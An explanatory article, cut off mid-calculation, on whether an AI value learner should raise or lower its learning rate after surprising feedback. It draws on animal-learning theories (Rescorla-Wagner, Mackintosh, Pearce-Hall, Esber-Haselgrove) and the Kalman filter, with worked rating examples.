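# Should an AI system learn more or less from feedback that surprises it?

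## What surprising feedback is, and what it means to learn more from it

A value learner is an AI system that uses people's feedback to estimate what they want, and acts on that estimate. Daniel Dewey formalised the idea in a 2011 proposal, which the web forum LessWrong summarises in its overview of value learning. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) rather than one fixed goal. It assigns each function a probability given the history so far, and chooses actions by their expected value across the pool.

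*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps notes on each user's preferences and edits them when the user objects. In the paper's example, a user named Kate says her favourite drink is Coke. The next day the assistant brings her a Coke, and she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee. Both corrections are surprising, because nothing in the notes predicted them, but they call for different edits. The first edit adds a condition to a preference that otherwise stands, and the second replaces an outdated entry.

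Researchers in animal learning, Bayesian statistics, language-model training and robotics have all faced the question of how far a surprise of this sort should move a learner's estimate. They have not settled on one answer, partly because "learning more" can mean several things.

### The forms feedback takes

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) sorts explicit human feedback into six types. A rating scores a piece of behaviour, on a scale of 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments. A comparison identifies the better of two pieces. A demonstration shows the behaviour the person wants, and a correction improves on something the system has just done, either by pushing a robot's arm to a better position or by specifying a better action. The remaining two types are descriptions, which evaluate a feature of behaviour in general, and comparisons between such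 descriptions.

Most of these fit one scheme. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a piece of feedback as a choice from a set of things the person could have done. If a candidate goal gives option *c* the score *r*(*c*), the person picks *c* with probability proportional to exp(*β* × *r*(*c*)). The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. The choice is random when *β* is zero, and the person always picks the best option when *β* is very large. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formula for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Because the scheme gives every form of feedback a probability under the learner's current estimate, a shove on a robot's arm can be surprising in the same sense as a low score.

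### The delta rule

Suppose an assistant moves a user's Friday meeting to free up the afternoon. It expects a rating of 7 out of 10, based on past ratings for this kind of action, but the user gives it a 2.

The prediction error is the feedback received minus the feedback expected, here 2 − 7 = −5. The standard way to learn from it is the delta rule, which Koch, Zika and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, take as the baseline for their models of human learning:

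new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error that the learner adds to its estimate. At a rate of 0.2, the new estimate is 7 + 0.2 × (−5) = 6. At a rate of 1, the assistant would lower its estimate to 2 and disregard all earlier feedback. At a rate of 0, the estimate would stay at 7 whatever the user did.

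If the user keeps giving 2s, the estimate falls from 6 to 5.2, then 4.56, then 4.05, so four ratings move it a little more than halfway from 7 to 2. If the 2 was a one-off and the ratings return to 7, the estimate rises from 6 to 6.2, then 6.36, and the effect of the 2 fades. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* points out that the rule amounts to an average of past experience weighted towards the recent. At a rate of 0.2, the latest rating has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on.

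### A larger update is not a higher rate

A fixed learning rate already makes the assistant change more after a larger surprise. The rating of 2 moved the estimate by a full point, while a rating of 6 would have moved it by 0.2. The open question is whether the rate itself should go up or down as the surprise grows.

*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) plots the change in a learner's estimate against the prediction error. A fixed learning rate gives a straight line whose slope is the rate. If the rate depends on surprise, the line bends, getting steeper or flatter towards the ends. The table gives invented numbers for one straight line and two bent ones, all starting from an estimate of 7.

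| Rating received | Prediction error | Fixed rate | Rate rises with surprise | Rate falls with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 0.2, new estimate 6.8 | 0.1, new estimate 6.9 | 0.3, new estimate 6.7 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.2, new estimate 6.4 | 0.3, new estimate 6.1 | 0.2, new estimate 6.4 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.2, new estimate 6.0 | 0.5, new estimate 4.5 | 0.05, new estimate 6.75 |

The last column shows damping, in which the learner gives surprising feedback less weight than its ordinary rule would. The damping here is so severe that the 2 moves the estimate less than the 6 does, so a very unhappy user has less effect than a mildly disappointed one. With gentler damping, such as a rate of 0.14 for the 2, the estimate would fall to 6.3. That is a smaller change than the fixed rate would give, but still bigger than the change the 4 produces. People who say that a system "learns less from surprise"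 may mean either kind of damping.

### Learning more now, or learning more next time

A surprise can also change how much an AI system learns from the surprising feedback itself, or how much it learns from the feedback that follows.

Koch and colleagues write down both possibilities. In what they call the surprise model, the size of today's prediction error sets today's learning rate. They also keep a running average of past surprises:

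new average = (1 − *π*) × old average + *π* × size of the prediction error

where *π* sets how quickly old surprises drop out. In their own study this average could sway which option people chose. In earlier work that they cite, an average of this kind sets the learning rate, and because today's error enters it only after today's update, the surprise speeds up later learning and leaves the present update alone. Animal-learning theorists have a name, associability, for how readily a cue enters into new learning, which works as a learning rate that depends on past experience.

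In the meeting example, say the assistant's errors have lately averaged 1 point, *π* is 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.2 times the average. When the assistant receives the 2, it applies its current rate of 0.2 and lowers its estimate from 7 to 6. The average error then rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, so the assistant applies a learning rate of 0.44 to the next rating. If that rating is another 2, the estimate falls to 4.24, compared with 5.2 under a fixed rate of 0.2. If it is a 7, the estimate recovers to 6.44 instead of 6.2. A surprise that affects later learning therefore gives the next rating more weight, whether that rating supports the surprising one or contradicts it. If the assistant had instead applied the rate of 0.44 to the first 2, its estimate would have fallen immediately to 4.8.

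People seem to react immediately to surprising outcomes. Koch and colleagues had 102 adults choose repeatedly between options that paid out points. On a fifth of draws, one option paid from a lower range, centred 35 points below its usual level. After one of these unusually low payouts, older adults became 17.6 percentage points less likely to pick that option over a worse one. For younger adults, the drop was 6.6 points and was not statistically significant. The option's odds never changed during a run, so a low payout did not mean it had become worse. Their models of the participants' choices also suggested that learning rates depend on how surprising the current outcome is, although individuals varied widely.

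### Two ways to measure surprise

Calling some feedback "more surprising" requires a measure of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning. Two of these matter most in debates about learning rates.

One is the size of the prediction error with its sign removed, which for the assistant is 5. The other is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the feedback, also known as Shannon surprise:

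surprise = −log P(feedback)

With natural logarithms, feedback that the learner thought certain scores 0, feedback it gave a 15% probability scores 1.9, and feedback it gave a 1% probability scores 4.6. Suppose two assistants both expect a rating of 7 and receive a 2. One had given a 2 a 15% probability because its user's ratings vary widely, while the other had given it 1% because its user's ratings are steady. The logarithmic measure is 1.9 for the first assistant and 4.6 for the second, although both made the same error of 5.

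The measures can differ even more than that. If a user gives a 9 five times out of seven and a 2 the other two times, the average is exactly 7. A rating of 2 is then 5 points below the expected rating, but its probability is 2/7, so its surprise is a modest 1.25. A rating of 7 would produce no prediction error but would be astonishing, because this user never gives one. Koch and colleagues chose an option with two clusters of payouts to separate large errors from improbable outcomes.

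Different measures of surprise often rank events in the same order. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this is true of the squared error and the logarithmic measure if the learner's expectation is a bell curve of fixed width. They prove the same for the absolute error and the logarithmic measure when the feedback is a pick from a list, such as a choice between two answers. If the learner gave 99% to one answer and the user prefers the other, the absolute error is 0.99 and the logarithmic surprise is 4.6. At 99.99%, the error rises only to 0.9999, but the surprise doubles to 9.2. Rules that scale learning by different measures can therefore treat extreme cases quite differently, even when the measures rank those cases in the same order.

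Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, object to measuring surprise by probability alone. Parking next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate is very improbable, but it surprises nobody because nobody expected any other car in particular. They argue that surprise should also depend on how committed the learner was to its belief. This objection matters little for ratings on a ten-point scale but more for typed corrections. Any exact sentence is improbable, so a low probability is not very informative until the learner compares it with what is normal for sentences of that length.

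### Four things a 2 can mean

The number 2 looks the same whatever produced it. At least four different causes could lie behind it, and they ask for different responses.

The assistant may have been wrong. Perhaps the user never liked having meetings moved without being asked, and the earlier ratings were few or came from easier cases. The feedback is then a genuine correction, and the assistant should move its estimate towards it, moving further if the old estimate rested on little evidence. It may need to change something narrower than the overall score. Kate's request for tea, for example, was also a genuine correction, but the right lesson from it was only about sleepy days.

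The user's wishes may have changed. Old ratings would then no longer reflect what the user wants, so the learner should give them less weight and rely more on new evidence. Liang and colleagues prove that if a user's preferences switch at most *K* times, an assistant that rewrites its notes at the first mistake after each switch makes at most about *K* mistakes, while one that never uses feedback on its finished actions makes mistakes in proportion to how long it runs. The proof assumes that the feedback reveals the correct action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that standard alignment methods model a person's preferences as a single unchanging reward function, so they cannot represent a change.

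The rating may have been a slip, or dishonest. A user who meant to tap 7 and hit 2 has told the assistant nothing about meetings, so the learner should ignore the rating or let later ones average it out. Slips are common enough to matter. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites findings that more than 25% of the labels in popular collections of human comparisons are noise. Averaging corrects random slips but not deliberate misreporting, because a user who thinks the action deserved a 5 can report a 2 every time to pull the estimate down harder. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single labeller who overstates a preference can, in the worst case, make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. To guard against such a labeller, the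 learner needs limits on how far any one person can move it.

Or the user may care about something that the assistant cannot represent. Perhaps moving the meeting embarrassed a junior colleague, and the assistant's model of the user covers free time, travel and punctuality but not other people's feelings. The true goal then lies outside the assistant's hypothesis space, the set of possible human goals it can represent. Any update will change the wrong item (the assistant might conclude that the user dislikes free afternoons), so the assistant needs to add a new item or ask the user. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a similar case with a robot. A person keeps pushing the robot's arm down so that a cup travels close to the table, but the robot's list of things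 people might care about does not include distance to the table. They add that a robot may still find a goal on its list that fits the push fairly well, and so mistake a gap in the list for slight noise in the person's movements.

The causes of surprising feedback are hard to tell apart from the feedback alone, even with plenty of it. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people who rate a learning agent raise their standards as it improves, so the same behaviour scores well early and badly later. Its evidence is that, in longer tasks, similar stretches of behaviour received different scores. That would fit a changing standard, but erratic raters would produce much the same pattern. Statisticians distinguish the two causes as volatility (how fast the true value changes) and stochasticity (how much individual pieces of feedback scatter around an unchanged value).

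Asking questions can help when the system already has the relevant feature but the teacher neglected it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that works out which aspects of a task its teacher neglected, then offers the teacher pairs of movements that differ in those aspects. The robot chooses among features it already has, so its questions would not uncover a missing one, such as the colleague's embarrassment.

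Some designs try to record the cause. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to record each belief about a user together with the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is still active, has been replaced by a newer preference, or has been withdrawn at the user's request. An order of oat milk "for this delivery only" stays in the record without affecting later orders, and a gift bought for a friend need not count as evidence of the buyer's own taste. The delta rule, by contrast, has only one estimate and one learning rate, so whatever the assistant believes about why the user gave a 2 has to go into the choice of that rate.

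## The Pearce-Hall and Mackintosh theories of animal learning

Psychologists who study animals were asking what sets a learning rate long before anyone proposed a value learner. In their standard experiment, Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral cue such as a tone comes before an outcome that matters to the animal, such as food or an electric shock. After several pairings, the animal's behaviour shows that it anticipates the outcome when it meets the cue. A rat that expects a shock, for example, presses a lever less often. The strength of the learned link is called the cue's associative strength, usually written *V*, and it corresponds to the meeting assistant's expected rating.

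Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn fastest about the cues that have best predicted outcomes. Five years later, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed nearly the opposite, that animals learn fastest about cues whose outcomes have just surprised them. Both theories were responses to problems with an older rule, in which surprise has no effect on the learning rate.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

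Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their rule in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call it the most influential theory in the field. On each trial,

change in *V* of a cue = *α* × *β* × (*λ* − combined *V* of all the cues present)

Here *λ* is the maximum associative strength that the outcome can support. It is larger for a stronger shock and zero when nothing happens. The number *α* depends on how noticeable the cue is, and *β* depends on the outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1, and their product is the learning rate. With a single cue, the equation is the delta rule.

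The combined prediction was new, and it explains an effect called blocking. Leon Kamin gave rats shocks after one cue until they expected them, then added a second cue and kept the shock the same. The rats learned very little about the second cue. Under the rule, the first cue already has a *V* equal to *λ*, so the prediction error is zero and the second cue's *V* does not change. A value learner built this way would behave similarly. If "moved without asking" already accounts for a user's low ratings, the assistant would not start attributing them to Fridays just because the latest unrequested move fell on a Friday.

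Blocking is less reliable than textbooks suggested. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) describes 15 failed attempts to reproduce it in mice and several strains of rat. A critic replied that known principles of learning could explain most of these results. The animals may have responded too weakly for any blocking to show, the two cues may have engaged the same sense, and rodents' tendency to notice tones more easily than lights may have affected some experiments. Both sides accept that the result probably depends on how noticeable the cues are.

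Other experiments challenged the fixed learning rate more directly. *A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) describes one in which Mackintosh added a new cue to a fully trained one for a single trial. The new cue gained as much strength as it would have with no earlier training, and further trials added nothing. On that first trial, the rats had therefore learned from a shock they fully expected.

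In a 1977 experiment by Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton, six groups of rats learned that a light came before a shock. The experimenters then presented a tone together with the light, and gave some groups an unexpected second shock ten seconds after the first. The extra shock did not increase learning about the tone on that trial, but on the next trial the rats that had received it learned more about the tone than the others did. The adults in Koch and colleagues' payout task, by contrast, seemed to react to surprise at once.

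### Mackintosh's rule: learn about the best predictor

Mackintosh let each cue have its own associability, *α*, and made it depend on the cue's record. His learning rule compares the outcome with what that one cue predicted:

change in *V* of cue A = *α* of A × *β* × (*λ* − *V* of A)

After each trial, the associability of A changes by comparison with the other cues present:

- it rises if |*λ* − *V* of A| is smaller than |*λ* − combined *V* of the other cues|
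- it falls if |*λ* − *V* of A| is equal or larger

The vertical bars mean absolute value. Suppose a shock has a *λ* of 1, a light has a *V* of 0.9 and a tone has a *V* of 0.2. The light's *V* differs from *λ* by 0.1 and the tone's by 0.8, so the light's associability rises and the tone's falls.

This explains the single-trial result. A new cue starts with normal associability, so it gains strength on its first trial. The trained cue turns out to be the better predictor, so the new cue loses associability and the animal learns little about it on later trials. An unexpected second shock makes the trained cue a less accurate predictor, so the new cue keeps more of its associability for the next trial.

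Experiments on "shifts" test the rule more broadly. Researchers show animals patterns that vary in colour and orientation, such as red or blue lines that run horizontally or vertically, and reward only one colour. They then introduce new colours and orientations. Some animals must again go by colour, while others must switch to orientation. If animals have learned to attend to colour in general, going by colour again should be easier than switching, and several studies found this. But Pearce and Bouton judge the evidence for Mackintosh's prediction contradictory overall.

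The support is stronger in people. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* cites a review that lists 18 articles in which people learned new things faster about cues that had previously been good predictors. The exact mechanism is less certain. In *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022) showed people a target together with one stimulus that always accompanied it and another that was unrelated to it. Participants knew both relationships well, but the strength of the association alone did not explain where they learned to look.

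For a value learner, Mackintosh's theory concerns which features of a situation should get the credit or blame for feedback. Suppose the assistant tracks the day of the week and whether it asked before moving a meeting. If asking predicts the user's ratings better than the day does, later ratings should change the assistant's view of asking faster than its view of weekdays. The theory doesn't address whether a rating of 2 should count for more than a rating of 6.

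The theory can also apply to people who give feedback, if the learner can check their predictions against an outcome. Suppose a manager and a colleague each tell the assistant how a user will react to a rescheduled meeting, and the user later gives a rating. The assistant then gives more weight in new learning to whoever came closer. If the manager and the colleague are each saying what they themselves want, no later outcome can show which of them predicted better, so the assistant cannot apply the rule.

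A source's poor record may also slow learning after the source improves. If the colleague had guessed for months and then started working closely with the user, the assistant would at first be slow to learn that the colleague's remarks had become informative.

### The Pearce-Hall rule: learn about what has just surprised you

Pearce and Hall reasoned from the cost of paying attention. They pictured learning as work done in a processor with limited capacity. An animal that already predicts an outcome correctly has nothing further to learn about the cue, so it can respond to the cue automatically and spend the capacity elsewhere. When the outcome surprises it, the cue needs processing again. In their rule, a cue's associability on one trial is the size of the prediction error on the trial before:

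associability now = |previous *λ* − previous combined *V*|

The change in the cue's associative strength is then

change in *V* = *S* × associability now × *λ*

where *S* depends on how intense the cue is.

In the second formula, the update depends on the previous trial's prediction error and the current outcome, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner update depends on the current prediction error. Suppose a rat has fully learned that a tone precedes a weak shock, with *λ* and *V* both at 0.4 and *S* at 0.5. The tone's associability is then zero. The experimenter now gives a strong shock with a *λ* of 0.8. The error is 0.4, but *V* changes by 0.5 × 0 × 0.8 = 0. That error becomes the associability for the next trial, so a second strong shock raises *V* by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. A delta rule with a rate of 0.5 would have raised *V* by 0.2 on the first strong shock.

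Pearce and Hall supposed that when an outcome falls short of what the animal expected, the animal keeps its old association and forms a new one between the cue and the outcome's absence. The animal's expectation is the strength of the old association minus that of the new one. The theory treats the absence as an event whose size equals the shortfall. The size of the current error therefore affects the update when the animal learns that an outcome has weakened or stopped, but not when it learns to expect more.

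The rule makes the odd prediction that omitting the weak shock will help the rat learn about a stronger one, even though the omission should teach it that the tone is becoming safer. Hall and Pearce tested this. They had already found in 1979 that rats trained with a tone and a weak shock were slow to learn that the tone now signalled a stronger one. Control rats, first trained with a light, learned faster about the tone although it was new to them as a signal. In the follow-up, a third group received the tone training and then heard the tone twice with no shock. These rats learned about the stronger shock as readily as the controls. In the numbers above, a single omission produces an error of 0.4, so associability is already 0.4 when the first strong shock arrives.

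In a companion experiment, two groups of rats learned that a tone preceded a weak shock, but one group received an unexpectedly strong shock on its last training trial. The experimenters then played the tone repeatedly without shock. On the first of these trials, the surprised rats were slightly more fearful than the others. They then lost their fear faster and were significantly less fearful on the later trials.

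Together these results suggest that surprise can speed up later learning about a cue, whether that learning raises or lowers what the animal expects. In the same way, an unexpected rating of 10 for moving a meeting would make the assistant quicker to lower its estimate if a string of 2s followed. This matters when a user's wishes change, because the early signs of a change may be mixed.

There is less evidence for the effect in people. The article that cites the 18 studies of predictiveness also describes an experiment similar to the omission study, in which people learned faster about a larger outcome if they had first had some trials without the expected outcome. A similar study did not find the effect, and unpublished attempts to repeat the original failed. *The onset of uncertainty facilitates the learning of new associations* (Easdale, Le Pelley and Beesley, 2019) reports that sudden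 changes in how uncertain the outcomes were helped people learn new associations. A cue that stops predicting the outcome may therefore lead to more learning than one that has always been unreliable.

### The hybrid rule, trial by trial

Letting one trial set the whole learning rate makes a learner jumpy, and Pearce and Hall acknowledged this in their original paper. They suggested averaging the errors from several past trials, possibly with more weight on recent ones, to limit the disruption from "chance or atypical" pairings. Pearce, Kaye and Hall adopted a weighted average of this kind in 1982. Later researchers, including Li, Schiller and colleagues (2011) in *Differential Roles of Human Striatum and Amygdala in Associative Learning*, combined the average with the ordinary delta rule:

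new estimate = old estimate + *κ* × associability × prediction error

Associability is the running average of errors described in the earlier meeting example, where each new error has weight *π*. The constant *κ* converts it into a learning rate. Each error now affects learning twice, first by multiplying the current update and then by entering the associability that governs the next one.

The table extends that example to five ratings and a second user, again with *κ* at 0.2 and *π* at 0.3. For both users, the estimate starts at 7 and associability at 1. The first user's wishes have changed, and every rating is now a 2. The second user is erratic, with ratings that alternate between 4 and 10 and average about 7.

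| Trial | Changed user: rating | Rate applied | New estimate | Erratic user: rating | Rate applied | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 6.00 | 4 | 0.20 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 4.24 | 10 | 0.32 | 7.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.55 | 3.01 | 4 | 0.44 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.52 | 2.49 | 10 | 0.52 | 8.08 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.28 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.61 |

The hybrid works well for the user who changed. Its learning rate rises while the errors are large and falls as the estimate approaches 2. With a fixed rate of 0.2, the estimate would still be 3.64 after five ratings.

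With the erratic user it does badly. Nothing about this person's wishes has changed, so the assistant should hold its estimate near 7. Instead each error raises the rate, the higher rate throws the estimate further off, and the next error is bigger. A fixed rate of 0.2 would have kept the estimate between 6.4 and 7.2. The hybrid treats every large error as a sign that it has something to learn, including errors that come from a user's inconsistency. (On a ten-point scale its rate could even pass 1, so a working system would need a cap. Pearce and Hall avoided the problem by keeping *λ* between 0 and 1.)

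People do not seem to make this mistake when they know that what they are estimating is stable. In *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020) asked 35 adults and 25 adolescents to estimate the average of a series of numbers. The true average stayed the same for 15 numbers at a time. In half of the series, the numbers scattered twice as widely as in the other half.

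The researchers computed each learning rate by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the latest prediction error. Rates fell as people saw more numbers and became more certain, as they would in a Pearce-Hall learner whose errors shrink. But how widely the numbers were scattered had no detectable effect on people's rates. The hybrid with fixed settings would use higher rates for widely scattered numbers, because they produce larger errors. Participants had been told how the task worked, so the result does not show what people do when they must discover for themselves whether an average is stable.

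### Evidence for both theories

A well-known finding about unlearning, the partial reinforcement extinction effect, appears to favour Mackintosh. Animals rewarded only some of the time usually take longer to stop responding once the reward ends than animals rewarded every time. An unreliable reward keeps producing prediction errors, so under the Pearce-Hall rule the cue should keep its associability and the animal should unlearn faster. Under Mackintosh's rule, a cue that predicts reward unreliably can lose associability, which would slow any later learning about it.

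Slow unlearning after unreliable reward is weak evidence for either theory of associability, because it can also be explained without any change in attention. If a cue leads to food half the time, three failures in a row have a one-in-eight chance even when nothing has changed. If the cue leads to food 95% of the time, the chance is one in 8,000. The animal with the reliable cue therefore has much better evidence that the reward has ended. Likewise, an assistant whose user has praised a habit on and off would have good reason to wait before concluding that the user no longer likes it.

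The effect also does not appear in every experiment. Sosa and Treviño describe experiments in which mice escaped from a water tank by swimming towards whichever of two images marked a hidden platform. Two groups saw the same pairs of images in opposite orders. For one group the images became more alike, so towards the end the mice made more errors and reached the platform less reliably. When the experimenters removed the platform, this group gave up searching sooner than the group whose task had become easier. Less reliable success led to faster unlearning, as Pearce and Hall would expect, although the groups also differed in the order of easy and hard problems.

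Haselgrove, Esber, Pearce and Jones (2010) compared the two theories more directly in *Two Kinds of Attention in Pavlovian Conditioning*. In four experiments, they trained rats with cues that always led to food and cues that only sometimes did, then tested how readily the rats used each kind of cue to solve a new problem. The rats learned faster about the unreliable cues after some kinds of training, and faster about the reliable cues after others. Both effects occurred in the same species and the same laboratory, so neither theory alone can explain both.

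Both effects have also appeared together in people. *Uncertainty and predictiveness determine attention to cues during human associative learning* varied how well cues predicted outcomes and how uncertain the outcomes were in one experiment, and found that each affected attention. Predictiveness also affected how fast people later learned something new about the same cues.

### Esber and Haselgrove's reconciliation

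One response is to give a learner two mechanisms, one for each effect. In 2011, Guillem Esber and Mark Haselgrove tried to explain both effects with a single principle, that a cue gains attention from every important outcome it predicts. They counted the absence of an expected outcome as an important outcome too, such as when a rat expects food and gets none.

As Sosa and Treviño set out the model, the attention that a cue gains through experience is proportional to a sum:

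acquired salience ∝ *V* + *V̄*

*V* is the cue's association with the outcome, and *V̄* is its association with the outcome's absence. The animal's expectation depends on the difference, *V* − *V̄*. "Salience" is how strongly the cue attracts attention, and in the model it acts as the cue's associability.

A tone that has always led to food might have a *V* of 1 and a *V̄* of 0, so the animal's expectation of food and the tone's acquired salience are both 1. A light that has led to food about half the time might have a *V* of 0.9 and a *V̄* of 0.4. The animal's expectation of food is then only 0.5, but the light's acquired salience is 1.3, so the animal will learn new things about the light faster. This reproduces the Pearce-Hall effect. A third cue that appears alongside a better predictor will gain little *V*, because the better predictor leaves little prediction error, so the third cue's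 salience stays low, as Mackintosh would expect.

Two further terms complete the rule. A cue begins with some salience because of its physical intensity, and it loses some when the surroundings make its appearance predictable:

total salience = initial salience + acquired salience − *k* × (how well the surroundings predict the cue)

with *k* between 0 and 1. The last term explains why animals are slow to learn about a sound that they have heard many times with no consequence.

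Sosa and Treviño cite a recent simulation study in which the model outperformed its predecessors. They also connect the model with three experiments on human eye movements by Pearson and colleagues. A distractor that sometimes signalled a reward and sometimes signalled nothing drew people's gaze more strongly than one that signalled less variable rewards, even when the less variable one was worth more on average. This result fits a rule based on the sum of *V* and *V̄* better than one based on average value. The model does not depend on either finding, but others have since derived both effects from statistical principles, and lesion studies have linked the Pearce-Hall effect to the amygdala.

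The model suggests that the assistant should pay most attention to features that have consequences, including those whose consequences vary. If moving a meeting without asking has led to ratings of both 9 and 2, the user cares about something in those cases that the assistant hasn't yet identified. A feature that has never been followed by strong approval or disapproval deserves less attention. This is a sensible way to choose which features to attend to, but it does not determine how far one surprising rating should move the assistant's estimate.

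### Outcomes that cannot be wrong

In all these experiments, the animal needs to predict the outcome itself. A strong shock to a rat may be unusual, and Pearce and Hall's average keeps one unusual trial from dominating later learning, but the shock cannot be a mistaken or dishonest report. The theories therefore have no term for the chance that an outcome misreports something else.

A rating is different because it is evidence of what a user wants, and that evidence may be poor. If the user hits 2 by mistake, the hybrid raises its learning rate just as it would after a genuine complaint. An insincere user could exploit this. In the table, the erratic user's five ratings leave the hybrid with a learning rate of 0.67. If that user had alternated on purpose and now gave a 1, the hybrid's estimate would fall by 3.1 points, from 5.6 to 2.5. A fixed-rate learner's estimate would fall by 1.1 points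 after the same rating.

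## How the cause of a surprise decides the right learning rate

Bayesian statisticians start from a possibility that the animal-learning rules leave out, that a rating may misreport what the user wants. They model how the feedback arises, including how the user's true opinion changes over time and how ratings scatter around it, and then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after each rating. The learning rate follows from these assumptions about the user, so nobody has to pick it in advance. Depending on the assumptions, the right rate may rise with surprise, fall with it, or, in the best-known case, not depend on it.

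### The Kalman filter

The best-known case is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Applied to the meeting assistant, it assumes that the user has a true opinion of having meetings moved, and that this opinion changes by a random step between ratings. The variance of the steps (their average squared size) is the volatility, *v*. Each rating equals the true opinion plus a random error, and the variance of the errors is the stochasticity, *s*. The filter also assumes that the steps and errors follow bell curves and that the learner knows *v* and *s*.

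The learner's belief is a bell curve too. Its centre, *m*, is the estimate, and its variance, *w*, measures how uncertain the learner is. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, set out the four equations that process each new rating:

prediction error = rating − *m*

learning rate = (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*)

new *m* = *m* + learning rate × prediction error

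new *w* = (1 − learning rate) × (*w* + *v*)

The first and third equations are the delta rule, and the second gives the learning rate. Its numerator is the learner's uncertainty about the user's opinion when the rating arrives, which is the uncertainty left over from before plus any drift since then. The denominator adds the scatter of the ratings, so it covers everything that could make a rating differ from the estimate. The rate is therefore the share of this total that comes from uncertainty about the opinion rather than from the scatter of the ratings. The fourth equation reduces the uncertainty after each rating, and *v* then adds some back.

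Suppose the assistant expects a 7 and receives a 2, and *w* is 1. If the user's opinion never changes but their ratings are erratic, so that *v* is 0 and *s* is 9, the learning rate is 1/10 = 0.1 and the estimate moves from 7 to 6.5. If the user rates carefully but often changes their mind, so that *v* is 8 and *s* is 1, the rate is 9/10 = 0.9 and the estimate falls to 2.5.

The rating of 2 was equally surprising in both cases, whether measured by prediction error or by logarithmic surprise. The three variances add up to 10 each time, so both assistants predicted that ratings would typically miss 7 by about 3 points, and both gave a 2 the same probability. A rule based only on the size of the surprise would have to use the same learning rate for both users, and that rate would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

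A third assistant might have met its user only recently. If *w* is 9, *v* is 0 and *s* is 1, the rate is again 0.9, this time because the old estimate rested on so little evidence. The new assistant's uncertainty then drops to 0.9, so its next two rates are 0.47 and 0.32, while the assistant with the changeable user keeps using a rate of about 0.9 indefinitely. In the filter, *w* represents the assistant's own ignorance, *v* represents changing wishes, and *s* represents slips. The filter has no separate term for a concern that the assistant cannot represent, such as the junior colleague's embarrassment.

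When *v* is zero, the rate keeps falling. For the erratic user it goes 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, which gives every rating equal weight in the average. When *v* is above zero, the rate settles at a constant, and the filter becomes the fixed-rate delta rule. The rate of 0.2 from the earlier examples is the right long-run choice for a user whose *v* is one twentieth of *s*.

The learning rate does not depend on how surprising a rating is. The prediction error appears in neither the equation for the learning rate nor the equation for *w*, so an engineer could calculate every rate before the first rating arrived. A 6 and a 2 would get the same rate. If drift and rating errors both follow bell curves of known width, drift accounts on average for the same fraction of every error, whether the error is 1 point or 5, so a large error is no better evidence of a changed mind than a small one.

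This makes the filter slow to adapt when its settings are wrong. Suppose the assistant assumes *v* is 0 and has lowered its rate to 0.01 over many ratings near 7. If the user's opinion then really changes and they start giving 2s, the first four lower the estimate by only 0.2 points in total, and the rate keeps shrinking however long the 2s continue. One remedy is to estimate *v* and *s* from the ratings themselves. Another is to drop the assumption that opinions change only in small steps and that ratings differ only slightly from the user's actual opinion.

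### When opinions can jump and ratings can misfire

Two kinds of rare event can produce a surprising rating. At a change point, the user's true opinion jumps to a new value and stays there. An outlier, which psychologists also call an oddball, is a single rating unrelated to the user's opinion, as when someone taps the wrong number.

Suppose the assistant's belief is centred on 7 with a variance of 1, and ordinary ratings scatter around the true opinion with a variance of 1. If nothing unusual happens, the learning rate is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The opinion has a 5% chance of jumping to a random point between 0 and 10 before each rating, and each rating has a 1% chance of being an outlier, equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 10.

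The user gives a 2. The assistant first asks how well each explanation predicts that rating. Under the ordinary explanation, ratings follow a bell curve around 7 with a variance of 2, and its height at 2 is only 0.0005. Under either rare event the height is about 0.1, because the possibilities spread evenly over ten points. The assistant then multiplies each height by the prior probability of the explanation:

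- ordinary rating: 0.94 × 0.0005 = 0.0005
- jump: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
- outlier: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

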